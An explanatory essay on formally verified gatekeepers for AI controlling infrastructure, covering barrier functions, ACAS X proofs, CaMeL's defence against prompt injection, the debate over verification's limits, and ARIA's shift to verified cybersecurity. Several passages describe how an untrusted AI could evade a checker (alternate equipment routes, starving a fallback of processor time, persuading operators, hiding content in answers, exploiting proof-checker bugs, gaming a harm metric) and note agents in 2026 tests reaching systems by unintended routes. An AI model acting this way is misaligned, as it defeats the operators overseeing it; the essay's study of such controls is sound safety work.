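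Delgrange (2026) concludes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that recent methods for keeping AI safe while it learns, including probabilistic shields, need an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, need fully known dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. A checker therefore has to account for how the infrastructure works, even though it can ignore how the AI works.

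### The nearest acceptable action

Many machines accept a continuous range of commands, so a checker can also make a small correction instead of switching to a different controller. Control barrier functions do this. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions*, such a function *h* is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the train, 2*s* − *v*² will do. The checker accepts only commands for which

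rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, *h* may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If α(*h*) is *kh* for a positive number *k*, then *h* never drops below its starting value times *e*^(−*kt*), which stays positive however much time *t* passes.

Among the acceptable commands, the checker picks the one nearest to the AI's proposal:

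minimise ‖*u* − *u*_proposed‖² subject to the rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*).

For many machines the command enters the inequality linearly. The problem is then a quadratic program, a standard type that computers can solve quickly.

If *u* is the train's acceleration, 2*s* − *v*² changes at the rate −2*v*(1 + *u*). The inequality then becomes *u* ≤ *kh*/(2*v*) − 1. At 18 metres per second with 200 metres left, the result for an AI that wants an acceleration of 1 depends on *k*:

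| *k* | Highest acceleration allowed | What the train does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | Accelerates at 1, as proposed |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | Almost holds its speed |
| 0.25 | −0.47 | Brakes gently |

The larger *k* is, the later and sharper the corrections. In a similar simulation, Hobbs and colleagues found that barrier functions were slightly more conservative than Simplex. But Simplex can switch rapidly between controllers near the edge of the safe region, which wears out equipment and jolts passengers.

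Ames and colleagues also prove that a controller obeying the inequality pulls the system back if noise pushes it out of the safe set. This holds only if some available command satisfies the inequality outside the set too. The train has no such command, because once 2*s* − *v*² is negative, even full braking can't raise it. Engineers therefore need a margin for modelling errors and for the time between the computer's corrections.

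### An automatic override that pilots accepted

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the system as an example of run time assurance, their general term for designs like Simplex. In this example the pilot is the unverified controller, and the fallback is one fixed manoeuvre.

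Its designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots could turn the system off, and one pilot warned during development that a single false pull-up would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, engineers decided that the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. It also stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

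The system therefore prevents fewer crashes than it could, so that people leave it switched on. Control-room staff might likewise disable a gatekeeper that often blocked good actions, and a proof that it never allows a bad one would then be of little use.

An F-16 about to hit the ground needs only one manoeuvre, but a system facing several dangers may need fallbacks that conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. A design with separate fallbacks might avoid the ground first and cross the boundary. A single fallback for both dangers could do better, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

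### Proofs about collision avoidance

ACAS X is a US Federal Aviation Administration system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It looks up the best advice in a table that divides encounters into 29,212,664 regions across five dimensions, according to *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X*. That is too many for a direct proof, so the researchers worked out mathematically the regions in which a piece of advice is safe, and compared the table with them. The table corresponds to the complex controller and the safe regions to the checker.

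*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the main theorem, which in slightly simpler notation is

(*init* ∧ *L*) → [ ((*advisory*; ?*L* ∪ *skip*); *acc*; *motion*)\* ] *nocol*.

Here *L* means that the current advice will keep the aircraft apart without any further advice. In each round, the system may issue new advice that passes the test *L*, or keep the old advice. The pilot then chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean that what follows holds after every possible run. So if the encounter starts safely and all new advice passes the test, the aircraft never collide.

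The theorem depends on assumptions, including how quickly the pilot reacts. Suppose another aircraft at the same height will pass in 12 seconds, and safety requires 100 feet of vertical separation. A pilot who starts climbing at 25 feet per second after 5 seconds gains 175 feet, which is enough. A pilot who starts after 9 seconds gains only 75 feet. The advice is the same in both cases, but a proof that assumes a 5-second reaction covers only the first. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the work to games, in which the proof has to hold whatever the other side chooses to do.

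The comparison showed that parts of the table were safe and found encounters where the advice conflicts with the theorem, as Symbolaris' *Case Study* also reports. A conflict doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because later advice might still separate the aircraft. But engineers can use the conflicts to find which parts of the table to examine, which would be hard to learn from testing a table this large.

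ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, has a variant that replaces a table of about 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with their own solver. One property was that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved it for all 42 networks they tested. Some checks of other properties failed or exceeded the time limit. The networks are small, with only 300 hidden neurons each. The proofs also cover only single pieces of advice, so they don't show that following a series of them prevents a collision.

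Proving that a neural network prevents collisions is harder. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* tries this for an even smaller network, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. It divides the possible encounters into 23.2 million cubes, of which about 185,000 are critical. The method proved only 21,400 of the critical cubes safe, or about 12 per cent. An AI that might run a grid would be much larger, so this result is the best argument for verifying the checker instead of the controller.

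### Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

A language model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this file to this address". A checker can compare each request with a formal policy before it is carried out. CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does this to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. One model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. Another reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the source of each piece of data, and blocks any call that the policy forbids for data from that source.

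On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes office and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The difference is modest, but somebody has to write the policies, and the guarantees are narrow. They limit where data can go and which calls it can influence. An attacker can still make the agent give the user a false summary of an email, because this requires no forbidden call.

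A policy of this kind has no model of the equipment behind the tool. It could cap the pumping rate for the water tank in the first section, but it couldn't keep the water level within limits. And a checker that can only refuse requests cannot enforce every rule.

Even with a good model, an untrusted AI could keep the tank close to 20 for months without breaking a rule, leaving the town almost no reserve for a fire. Closing such gaps takes a longer specification, which makes it harder to keep the checker small. Hobbs and colleagues say run time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

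### Every path to the equipment

All these guarantees assume that every command passes through the checker. *Certified Control* (2021) counts a monitor as a trusted base only if it is properly isolated and its check is sufficient for safety. If the monitor is a simpler controller, the trusted base also includes the switch that lets it veto the main controller. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not corrupt the verified part, and that the verified part must always run on time. An AI that can't change the fallback could still disable it by using up the processor time the fallback needs. One of Sha's remedies is to build the safety controller directly into a chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it.

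Engineers can trace the wires from an aircraft's controller to its control surfaces. A water company has more routes to trace, since its pumps may accept commands from a maintenance laptop, a supplier's remote login or a backup control room. An AI with access to any of these could bypass the checker. In tests in 2026, AI agents reached real systems by routes the test designers had not intended.

An AI that can't open a valve may still be able to persuade an operator to open it, and if operators can override the gatekeeper, their command won't need a certificate. Before relying on the proof, a utility would therefore need to list everyone and everything that can move its equipment, and update the list whenever somebody installs a new connection.

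## The case that proofs about models do not make the world safe

A water company could route every command through its gatekeeper and still run out of water, because the proofs are about a model of the tank, which may not match the real one. Andrew Dickson generalizes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and concludes that verification won't give strong guarantees against the main threats from AI in the near term. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that searches for inputs that make a Python program break its stated rules. He considers verification one useful method among several, but thinks its advocates claim too much. Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

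Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann agree that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools. Ammann's design therefore checks what the AI proposes and does not try to verify the network itself. The two disagree about the world model and the specification.

### A proof about landing software

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover parachutes, dust or a faulty transistor. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

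Dickson treats self-driving cars as the fairest test of what verification can do for AI. Their makers have spent heavily, lives depend on the result, and engineers verify parts of the software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. He argues that this is because a proof must start from a complete set of rules, and physics, chemistry and biology don't provide one.

Dalrymple and colleagues disagree about physics. They argue that the best current theories are completely accurate within certain domains, so a specification can require the system to stay within them. They also admit that a proof starting from physical laws would take an immense amount of computing. Nobody is going to derive a pumping station's behavior from its atoms, so a different reply matters for infrastructure.

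### True without being exact

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is true whether it turns out to be 12 or 49. A guarantee needs a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. The water tank model, which allows any demand from 5 to 15 units, is an attempt at one.

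This answers the objection that a model has to reproduce the world in detail, but it doesn't show that the bounds are right. Engineers can widen the bounds for safety, but they lose freedom. If demand can reach 25, the verifier at level 25 has to require pumping at least 20, where before it accepted 10. If demand can reach 26, one unit more than the pump can add, no safe set exists, so the verifier can't guarantee safety.

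Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on Ammann's article, calls it risible to claim that bounds can be both sound and useful. The tank example shows that this is too sweeping, because a limit of 25 is cautious and still leaves a workable mandate. But it also shows how suddenly a useful bound can become useless. Somebody has to find out for each real system whether a sound bound would also be useful.

Ammann's own example is weaker than the tank example. She describes a Google DeepMind robot that learned table tennis in a simulation that used three imaginary springs to model the soft rubber of the bat. She acknowledges that this approximation had no certified limit on its error. It was good enough for the robot to beat most human players in a game where a player only has to be right most of the time.

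### The argument over DNA

Critics and defenders argue most about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous sequences. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was about the limit of the science. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

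Ammann proposes a much narrower check. A virus has to get into a cell, so a program could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus in, the sequence passes. This doesn't require simulating a body, and she accepts that it would also block some useful gene therapies. But it covers only one route to harm. A sequence encoding a toxin that bacteria produce outside human cells would pass.

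Omohundro's answer, also in a comment on Ammann's article, is still more modest. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. I think this is the reply that works, in the sense that engineers could plausibly build the machine.

It also leaves all the biology to the board, which has to know which sequences are safe. A grid operator could do the same with a list of approved switching sequences. Proving that the gatekeeper follows the list would be easy, because the engineers who wrote it would already have done the hard part, which is deciding which switching sequences are safe.

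### Data that nobody can collect

A model also needs data on the system's current state. Dickson points out that Google's researchers took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. He complains that Dalrymple and colleagues address the problem only in a footnote. There they concede that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They recommend inferring such facts from data and allowing cautiously for what remains unknown.

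Ammann says that complete data matter only for exact predictions, and for the tank she is right. Suppose the level gauge reads 25 but may be wrong by 3 either way. The true level could be as low as 22, so the verifier requires pumping at least 13 instead of 10, and the guarantee holds even though nobody knows the true level.

This works as long as the error stays small. If an error of 3 units either way doubled every hour, it would grow to 48 units in four hours, and the possible levels would span 96 units when the permitted range is only 70 wide. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the method for domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots.

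Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates keep to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that the work is important. He adds that these are often different advocates. The objection counts against verification as a general answer to AI risk, but much less against a gatekeeper for a grid, which is on Ammann's list.

### What the specification leaves out

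Even a perfect model doesn't specify what people want from the system. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that people can often find a measurable stand-in for a vague idea such as harm, and that the stand-in tracks the idea in normal conditions. It may stop doing so once a capable AI optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, a utility might measure harm by the number of customers without power. An AI could keep that number low by always disconnecting the hospital, which counts as one customer.

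Ammann gives several replies, of unequal strength:

- Engineers can specify which states the system must not enter, without describing everything people value. This works for frequency limits and water levels, but it leaves out whatever nobody thought to list.
- The verifier can check that a fallback could still recover, which is easier than checking safety in full. But recovery means returning to acceptable states, so somebody still has to define them.
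- AI can search for surprising cases that a draft permits. This should find some gaps, though nobody can tell from it how many are left.
- Other approaches to AI safety have the same problem, and a written specification at least lets outsiders criticise it. This is true, but it is a reason to prefer specifications to hidden assumptions and no evidence that a given one is complete.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can require the whole car to keep its distance from obstacles. Infrastructure has the same advantage, since a grid operator can limit the load on a line without defining a good demand forecast.

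An AI could also hide something harmful in an answer that meets the specification. Ammann proposes to accept an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. When the tank is at level 25, any answer from 10 to 25 is acceptable, so the specification would need a tiebreaker such as "pump as little as possible". The AI would then have to pump 10 and could no longer fill the tank while electricity is cheap, unless the tiebreaker took prices into account.

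Dalrymple estimates that provably safe solutions of this kind could eventually handle tasks amounting to 5 to 12 per cent of GDP, according to the show notes for the podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2026). That would be a large market, but it would leave out most of the economy.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds's most general objection is that a world model, a specification and a verifier don't solve the safety problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Advocates still have to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing possible threats and asking directly whether each is serious.

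Defenders reply that every safety method makes assumptions, and that these are at least explicit in a model. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks verification is useless, but a less convincing defence of the word "guarantee". Methods also differ in how much they assume. For example, a test on a real pump doesn't require an equation for the pump's physics.

Dickson adds that a proof describes a design, and that it is hard to tell whether an actual machine matches it. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures that tie a certificate to a particular system. A signature can show that a computer is running the verified program, but somebody still has to inspect the equipment to check, for example, that an electrician connected the right valve.

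Some of the disagreement comes from what different advocates have promised. Dickson says they expect failure rates of zero. Ammann replies that a guarantee can also be a limit on a probability. The 2024 framework allows this, so Dickson's claim is too strong as a description of that paper. But Tegmark did set a standard like that in his 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he wanted harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics.

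### How often the model may be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues carry doubt about the model into the guarantee with their bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε limits the chance that the model is wrong in any one of *n* steps, given that it has been right so far. With steps of an hour, the result depends heavily on ε:

| Chance of a wrong model in any hour | Safe for a day, at least | Safe for a year, at least |
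|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.00016 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.416 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99998 | 0.991 |

Dickson expects guarantees to hold only for short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can still be useful if the verifier rechecks the system before each one expires. The table supports Ammann's reply for a single day, but 365 daily guarantees of 0.976 multiply to 0.00016, the same as one guarantee for the year. Rechecking helps only if engineers use the new data to correct the model, or if the system can fall back safely when the model fails.

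These figures are lower bounds, and the true chance of staying safe may be much higher. The proof guarantees safety only in runs where the model stays right, but other runs can also be safe. If the town draws 16 units while the tank stands at 60, the model is wrong but no harm results. If only one model error in 1,000 came at a moment when it could do harm, an ε of 1 in 1,000 would give a probability of about 0.991 of staying safe for the year. But to know what fraction of errors could do harm, engineers need evidence about what happens outside the model.

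The bound is also pessimistic when errors have a common cause. Suppose the model is perfect except for a 10 per cent chance that it omits some mechanism, which would cause an error in one hour out of 100. The chance of an error in the first hour is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, and it falls with every hour that passes without one. The formula gives a probability of 0.00016 that the model stays right for the year, but the true probability is about 0.90. Proofs cannot raise that figure, because it depends on whether the mechanism exists.

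Engineers could estimate ε by running the model beside the real equipment and counting the hours in which the measurements fall outside the model's bounds. If there are none in *N* independent hours, they can be 95 per cent confident that ε is below about 3/*N*. To show that ε is below one in a million, they need 3 million such hours, which is 342 years at one site or one year at 342 similar sites.

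Engineers can reach low failure probabilities faster by combining components. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant parts fail independently, each with probability 1/*n*, both fail with probability 1/*n*². Two level gauges that are each wrong one hour in 1,000 would then both be wrong one hour in a million. But if one flood can damage both gauges, their failures are not independent. For events with no record, such as a new kind of equipment fault, experts have to estimate ε by judgement.

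The sceptics are therefore right that the number in the guarantee comes from testing and judgement. The proof still changes what people have to test. They can check the model before any AI controls the equipment, and the result is useful for every controller that relies on it. But a new controller may take the system into states that the old records hardly cover. Operators who kept the tank near 60 for years would have learned little about how it behaves at 20. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations.

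A runtime monitor offers some protection when the model fails. Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if its advocates really believed they had a guarantee. This is fair criticism of the word "guarantee", since the guarantee holds only while the model matches the world, and the monitor checks whether it still does. The monitor helps only if it detects a mismatch early enough for the fallback to work.

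### What Rice's theorem rules out

Another common objection is that verification is mathematically impossible. It is based on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a given way and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

For example, suppose a tool could always determine whether a control program will ever open a certain breaker. For any program *P* that has nothing to do with breakers, we could write a controller that runs *P* and opens the breaker when *P* finishes. The tool could then determine whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every *P*, so the tool can't exist.

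The theorem is about a single tool that handles all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular controller is safe, and many controllers have short proofs. A verifier that always answers and never accepts an unsafe program must refuse some safe ones, just as a gatekeeper refuses anything it can't certify in time. If the AI has to supply a proof with its proposal, the checker only needs to check each step of that proof, which always takes a finite amount of time.

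Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real controller has a finite number of states, so a program could in principle examine them all. This is often impractical, because even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For infrastructure, the drawback of undecidability is that the gatekeeper may refuse some good actions. The theorem has no bearing on whether the model matches the grid.

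### Changes of mind since 2024

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help soon with models and specifications, which he considers harder. Ammann replied in early 2025 that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year, and that AI assistants for modelling would follow. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reports that AI could write code together with a proof of its correctness in 82 per cent of attempts in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

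These results strengthen the part of the case Dickson had already granted. A proof about software can start from the programming language's exact rules, but a water network has unrecorded leaks and old valves, and an AI can be good at proofs without knowing where they are. Tegmark has also shifted his emphasis from making harm physically impossible to using AI to write verified software.

Dalrymple has changed his mind more openly. He left ARIA's programme, but in the interview he still defends the engineering, comparing unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use inside a containment vessel. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes, he gave up the premise that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, citing China's drive to make its own advanced chips. His largest claim for verified AI depended on that agreement between rivals. He now hopes that well-behaved AIs will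 form a defensive coalition and use formal tools to prove things to one another. His confidence that there will be enough such AIs rests on his own conversations with them, and he says he can't transfer that evidence to anyone else.

Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) discusses building a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, and he offered to bet against the project. Under his proposed terms, he wins if nobody has verified such a design and made at least three working copies by the end of 2026. He loses if experts have seriously tried to pick the lock and failed by the end of 2027. Although a lock is far simpler than a grid, the discussion soon turned to what would count as picking it, and the two sides agreed to leave disputes to an arbiter.

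## The case for verifying the infrastructure instead of empowering an AI

Engineers can prove more about software than about locks or pipes, because a program follows exact rules. Ammann and her colleagues at ARIA, who set out to build a gatekeeper for AI in safety-critical work, now put software first. In their new plan, AI writes programs together with proofs that they are secure, a small checker confirms the proofs, and operators install the programs in firewalls, login systems and controllers. If attackers had fewer ways into a grid or a water network, its owners would have less need for an AI gatekeeper with the power to open breakers.

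### Why defenders could gain the advantage

Defenders have to secure every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one. In its May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA blames this imbalance on how people build software today. A cyberattack makes code do something its designers did not intend. If engineers specify everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker has no unintended behavior to exploit.

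Suppose a pump controller receives messages over the internet, and each message begins with its length. An attacker sends a message with a stated length of 200 bytes that contains only 4. A program that doesn't check the length reads the other 196 bytes from neighbouring memory, which may hold a password. Testers can try many malformed messages, but there are about 10²⁴¹ possible messages that are exactly 100 bytes long. A proof that the program never reads past the end of a message covers every possible message.

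This proof holds whatever the attacker sends, and it needs no forecast of demand or weather. That puts it close to level 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models, where a property must hold in every possible world. The sceptics' objection that nobody can model the world accurately enough is therefore much weaker here.

The proof does need a model of the machine that runs the program. Correct source code can still become a vulnerable program if the compiler mistranslates it into machine instructions. ARIA wants to extend proofs down through the compiled program to the hardware, because attackers can work at any layer below the verified one. That will take research, since manufacturers typically describe a processor's behaviour only in hundreds of pages of prose that contains ambiguities.

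ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work by sending data to running code. This leaves out tricking staff, exploiting badly configured systems, compromising suppliers and reading secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. By ARIA's estimate, pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so perfect proofs for all software would leave the other 60 to 70 per cent untouched. Losses might fall by less than 30 to 40 per cent, because attackers who lose one route can try another.

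AI has made flaws in ordinary software easier to find. ARIA cites two results from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people had missed for 27 years. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to the machine.

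### How ARIA changed course

ARIA originally planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper workflow needed. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the award. Dalrymple, who still directed the programme, told ARIA in an interview that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought developers would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

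In the same interview he proposed a verified firewall as the first demonstration, to protect connections between infrastructure systems over the open internet. He had come to expect AI to change society sooner, so the programme had to have an effect sooner, and work on information technology gives faster feedback. He also wanted tools that would let people oversee AI systems carrying out long research projects by themselves.

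ARIA next cancelled the second phase of its cyber-physical applications, in which teams would have used verified AI on physical systems such as energy networks. ARIA (2024) had planned to spend £8.4 million on this phase, after £5.4 million on the first. The first-phase teams kept their funding. One of them had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

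The applications were meant to show AI companies a safer way to offer powerful models than a general-purpose chat interface. Customers would get results with quantitative safety guarantees instead of open access to the model. But ARIA says rapid progress falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A guarded interface does little to reduce the danger if people can get an equally capable model without the guard.

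In May 2026 Ammann, by then the programme's director, published its second thesis, which moves the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof and makes cybersecurity the first application. She writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and that the programme will therefore work to make society more resilient. Control of energy, transport and water systems remains a later goal.

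The change of course is weak evidence about whether AI gatekeepers would work, and better evidence that their own advocates don't expect the world to adopt them in time. None of the reasons for it is that a verified grid controller failed or turned out to be impossible. The £18 million award was stopped for an optimistic reason about feasibility, which is that Dalrymple expected the missing abilities to arrive without ARIA's money. The physical applications ended because of what AI companies release, and the hope of consensus faded because of politics. The choice of cybersecurity reflects urgency but also a judgement about feasibility, since ARIA calls the ways to attack code bounded and, in principle, fully describable, which nobody there claims about everything that can go wrong on a grid.

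### Who got the money

The May 2026 call offered £20 million and closed its first round on 1 July. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build verified components, at roughly £2.5 to £3.5 million each, and one "red team" to attack what they built. It has since funded eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA now accepts proposals on a rolling basis.

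The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component while the red team watches. The red team then has a week to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the attack and choosing a new target. ARIA included the attacks because a specification may be incomplete or may rest on assumptions that fail in use. The projects are planned to run from September 2026 to November 2027, so they have had little time to produce results.

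One of ARIA's example targets is the software that runs on top of WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections, and decides which devices may connect to which others. At a water company, the proof would have to show that only authorised devices can reach a given pump, even after staff register a laptop, replace its key or cancel its access. A contractor who left last year could then no longer get in through a forgotten setting. The proof would assume that the encryption works and that the company's record of who owns each device is correct. If a clerk registered an attacker's laptop as an engineer's, the verified software would let the attacker in.

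### The helicopter test

ARIA's main evidence that verified software withstands attack is HACMS, a 2010s programme from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive, so ARIA is not an impartial judge of the programme's success.

The best-known test used Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. At the start of the programme, attackers could have taken it over fairly easily. Engineers then rebuilt critical parts of its software and ran its programs on seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which memory and devices each program can use. The proofs about seL4 show that a program confined to one compartment can affect other compartments only through channels the engineers have opened.

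The attacking team had six weeks, and the engineers gave it control of the compartment that ran the camera, a head start that real attackers would rarely have. The team could not get from there to the flight controls.

The test shows only that one team failed in six weeks, and another might have succeeded given a year. But it supports the proof where proofs are weakest, which is whether the model of the machine matches the real one. It also shows that engineers may need to verify only a small part of a system. The camera software was ordinary, unverified code, and its flaws stopped mattering once it was securely isolated. A water company could likewise keep its old billing and maintenance programs if a verified kernel separated them from the pumps.

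A kernel cannot check whether a command sent through a permitted channel is wise. If the attackers had controlled a program with permission to steer, seL4 would have passed on their commands.

### What a proof costs

The seL4 kernel has about 9,300 lines of code, and ARIA estimates that verifying it took about 27 person-years. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who published the proof in 2009, put the figure at about 20, of which 11 went into the proof of this kernel and the rest into research and tools that later projects could reuse. They also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took another six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

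At 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, one person verifies about 340 lines a year. A system of 30 million lines, which is smaller than Linux, would take about 87,000 person-years, and probably more, because verification effort has historically grown faster than code size, so nobody is going to verify a utility's software that way. ARIA therefore prefers components that operators can add at the boundaries of existing systems, because utilities depend on old code and can't shut down to replace it.

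Verifying even these components requires writing proofs much faster. ARIA expects a blue team to have two to four people. At the seL4 rate, four people would verify about 160 lines in a six-week cycle. They would have to work almost 60 times as fast to finish something of seL4's size in that time. ARIA is betting that AI can provide much of this speedup, and expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing.

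### What AI has proved so far

The success rates that Tegmark quoted for Dafny, Rust and Lean come from a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications. General-purpose language models received only a specification and had to produce a program that provably met it. Newer models may well do better, but the benchmark covers only the work that comes after someone has specified what the program should do.

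*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) surveys systems that take on more of the work, several of which Lahiri, a Microsoft researcher, helped to build. VeriStruct handles whole modules of code that store and organise data, and verified nearly all the functions in 11 of them. Another system trains on its own proofs, after filtering out those with poor specifications, and was 3.6 times as accurate as GPT-4o without such training.

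3DGen may be the most useful of these systems for infrastructure. It deals with malformed messages. AI agents translate the prose of an internet standard into a precise description of the message format. They use automatically generated tests to find where the description needs work. A verified tool then turns the finished description into a program that reads such messages and provably stays within its own memory. 3DGen has produced programs for 20 standard formats, including those that browsers use to look up addresses and set up secure connections. The AI writes no proofs, because the tool guarantees that every program it produces correctly implements the description. If the AI misreads the standard, the program is still safe from memory errors but may reject good messages or accept bad ones.

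Most of these results concern small, self-contained problems. Lahiri points out that real software changes stored data, depends on other programs and does several things at once, and that language models still struggle with some of the logic that richer specifications require. For example, a flaw found in 2024 in SSH, the standard program for logging in to servers remotely, depended on one piece of code interrupting another at the wrong moment, which no check of the individual functions would reveal. ARIA suggests a verified SSH boundary as a target, including the rules for such interruptions, but no one has yet shown that AI can routinely verify systems like this.

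AI also makes bugs in the proof checker a greater risk. An AI that tries millions of possible proofs may come across one that is wrong but exploits a bug in the checker. The checker would then certify a false theorem, and everyone who relied on it would be worse off than with no certificate. ARIA therefore lists proof checkers among the programs it wants teams to verify.

### Saying what the software should do

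As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specification. Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. AI can write a correct program and proof for either, and only the user knows which is right.

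A specification can also be too weak, and experts may not notice. GPT-4 wrote one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", although a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The first requirement reads

*x* in result → *x* in both lists,

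and it should have been

*x* in result ↔ *x* in both lists.

A water company could make the same mistake with remote access. A system that lets nobody log in satisfies the rule "everyone who can log in is authorised", and the company might discover the problem only when staff need access during a flood.

Lahiri found the error with a method that scores a specification before anyone writes the program. It takes an input with its correct output, which the specification should accept. It then alters the output and counts how many of the wrong versions the specification rejects. With the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the two versions of the specification do as follows:

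| Result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty | Accepts | Rejects |

The original rejects two of the four wrong results and the corrected version rejects all four. In Lahiri's full evaluation, the method also exposed three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors. But the score is reliable only if somebody supplies correct outputs and the alterations resemble mistakes that people and AI really make.

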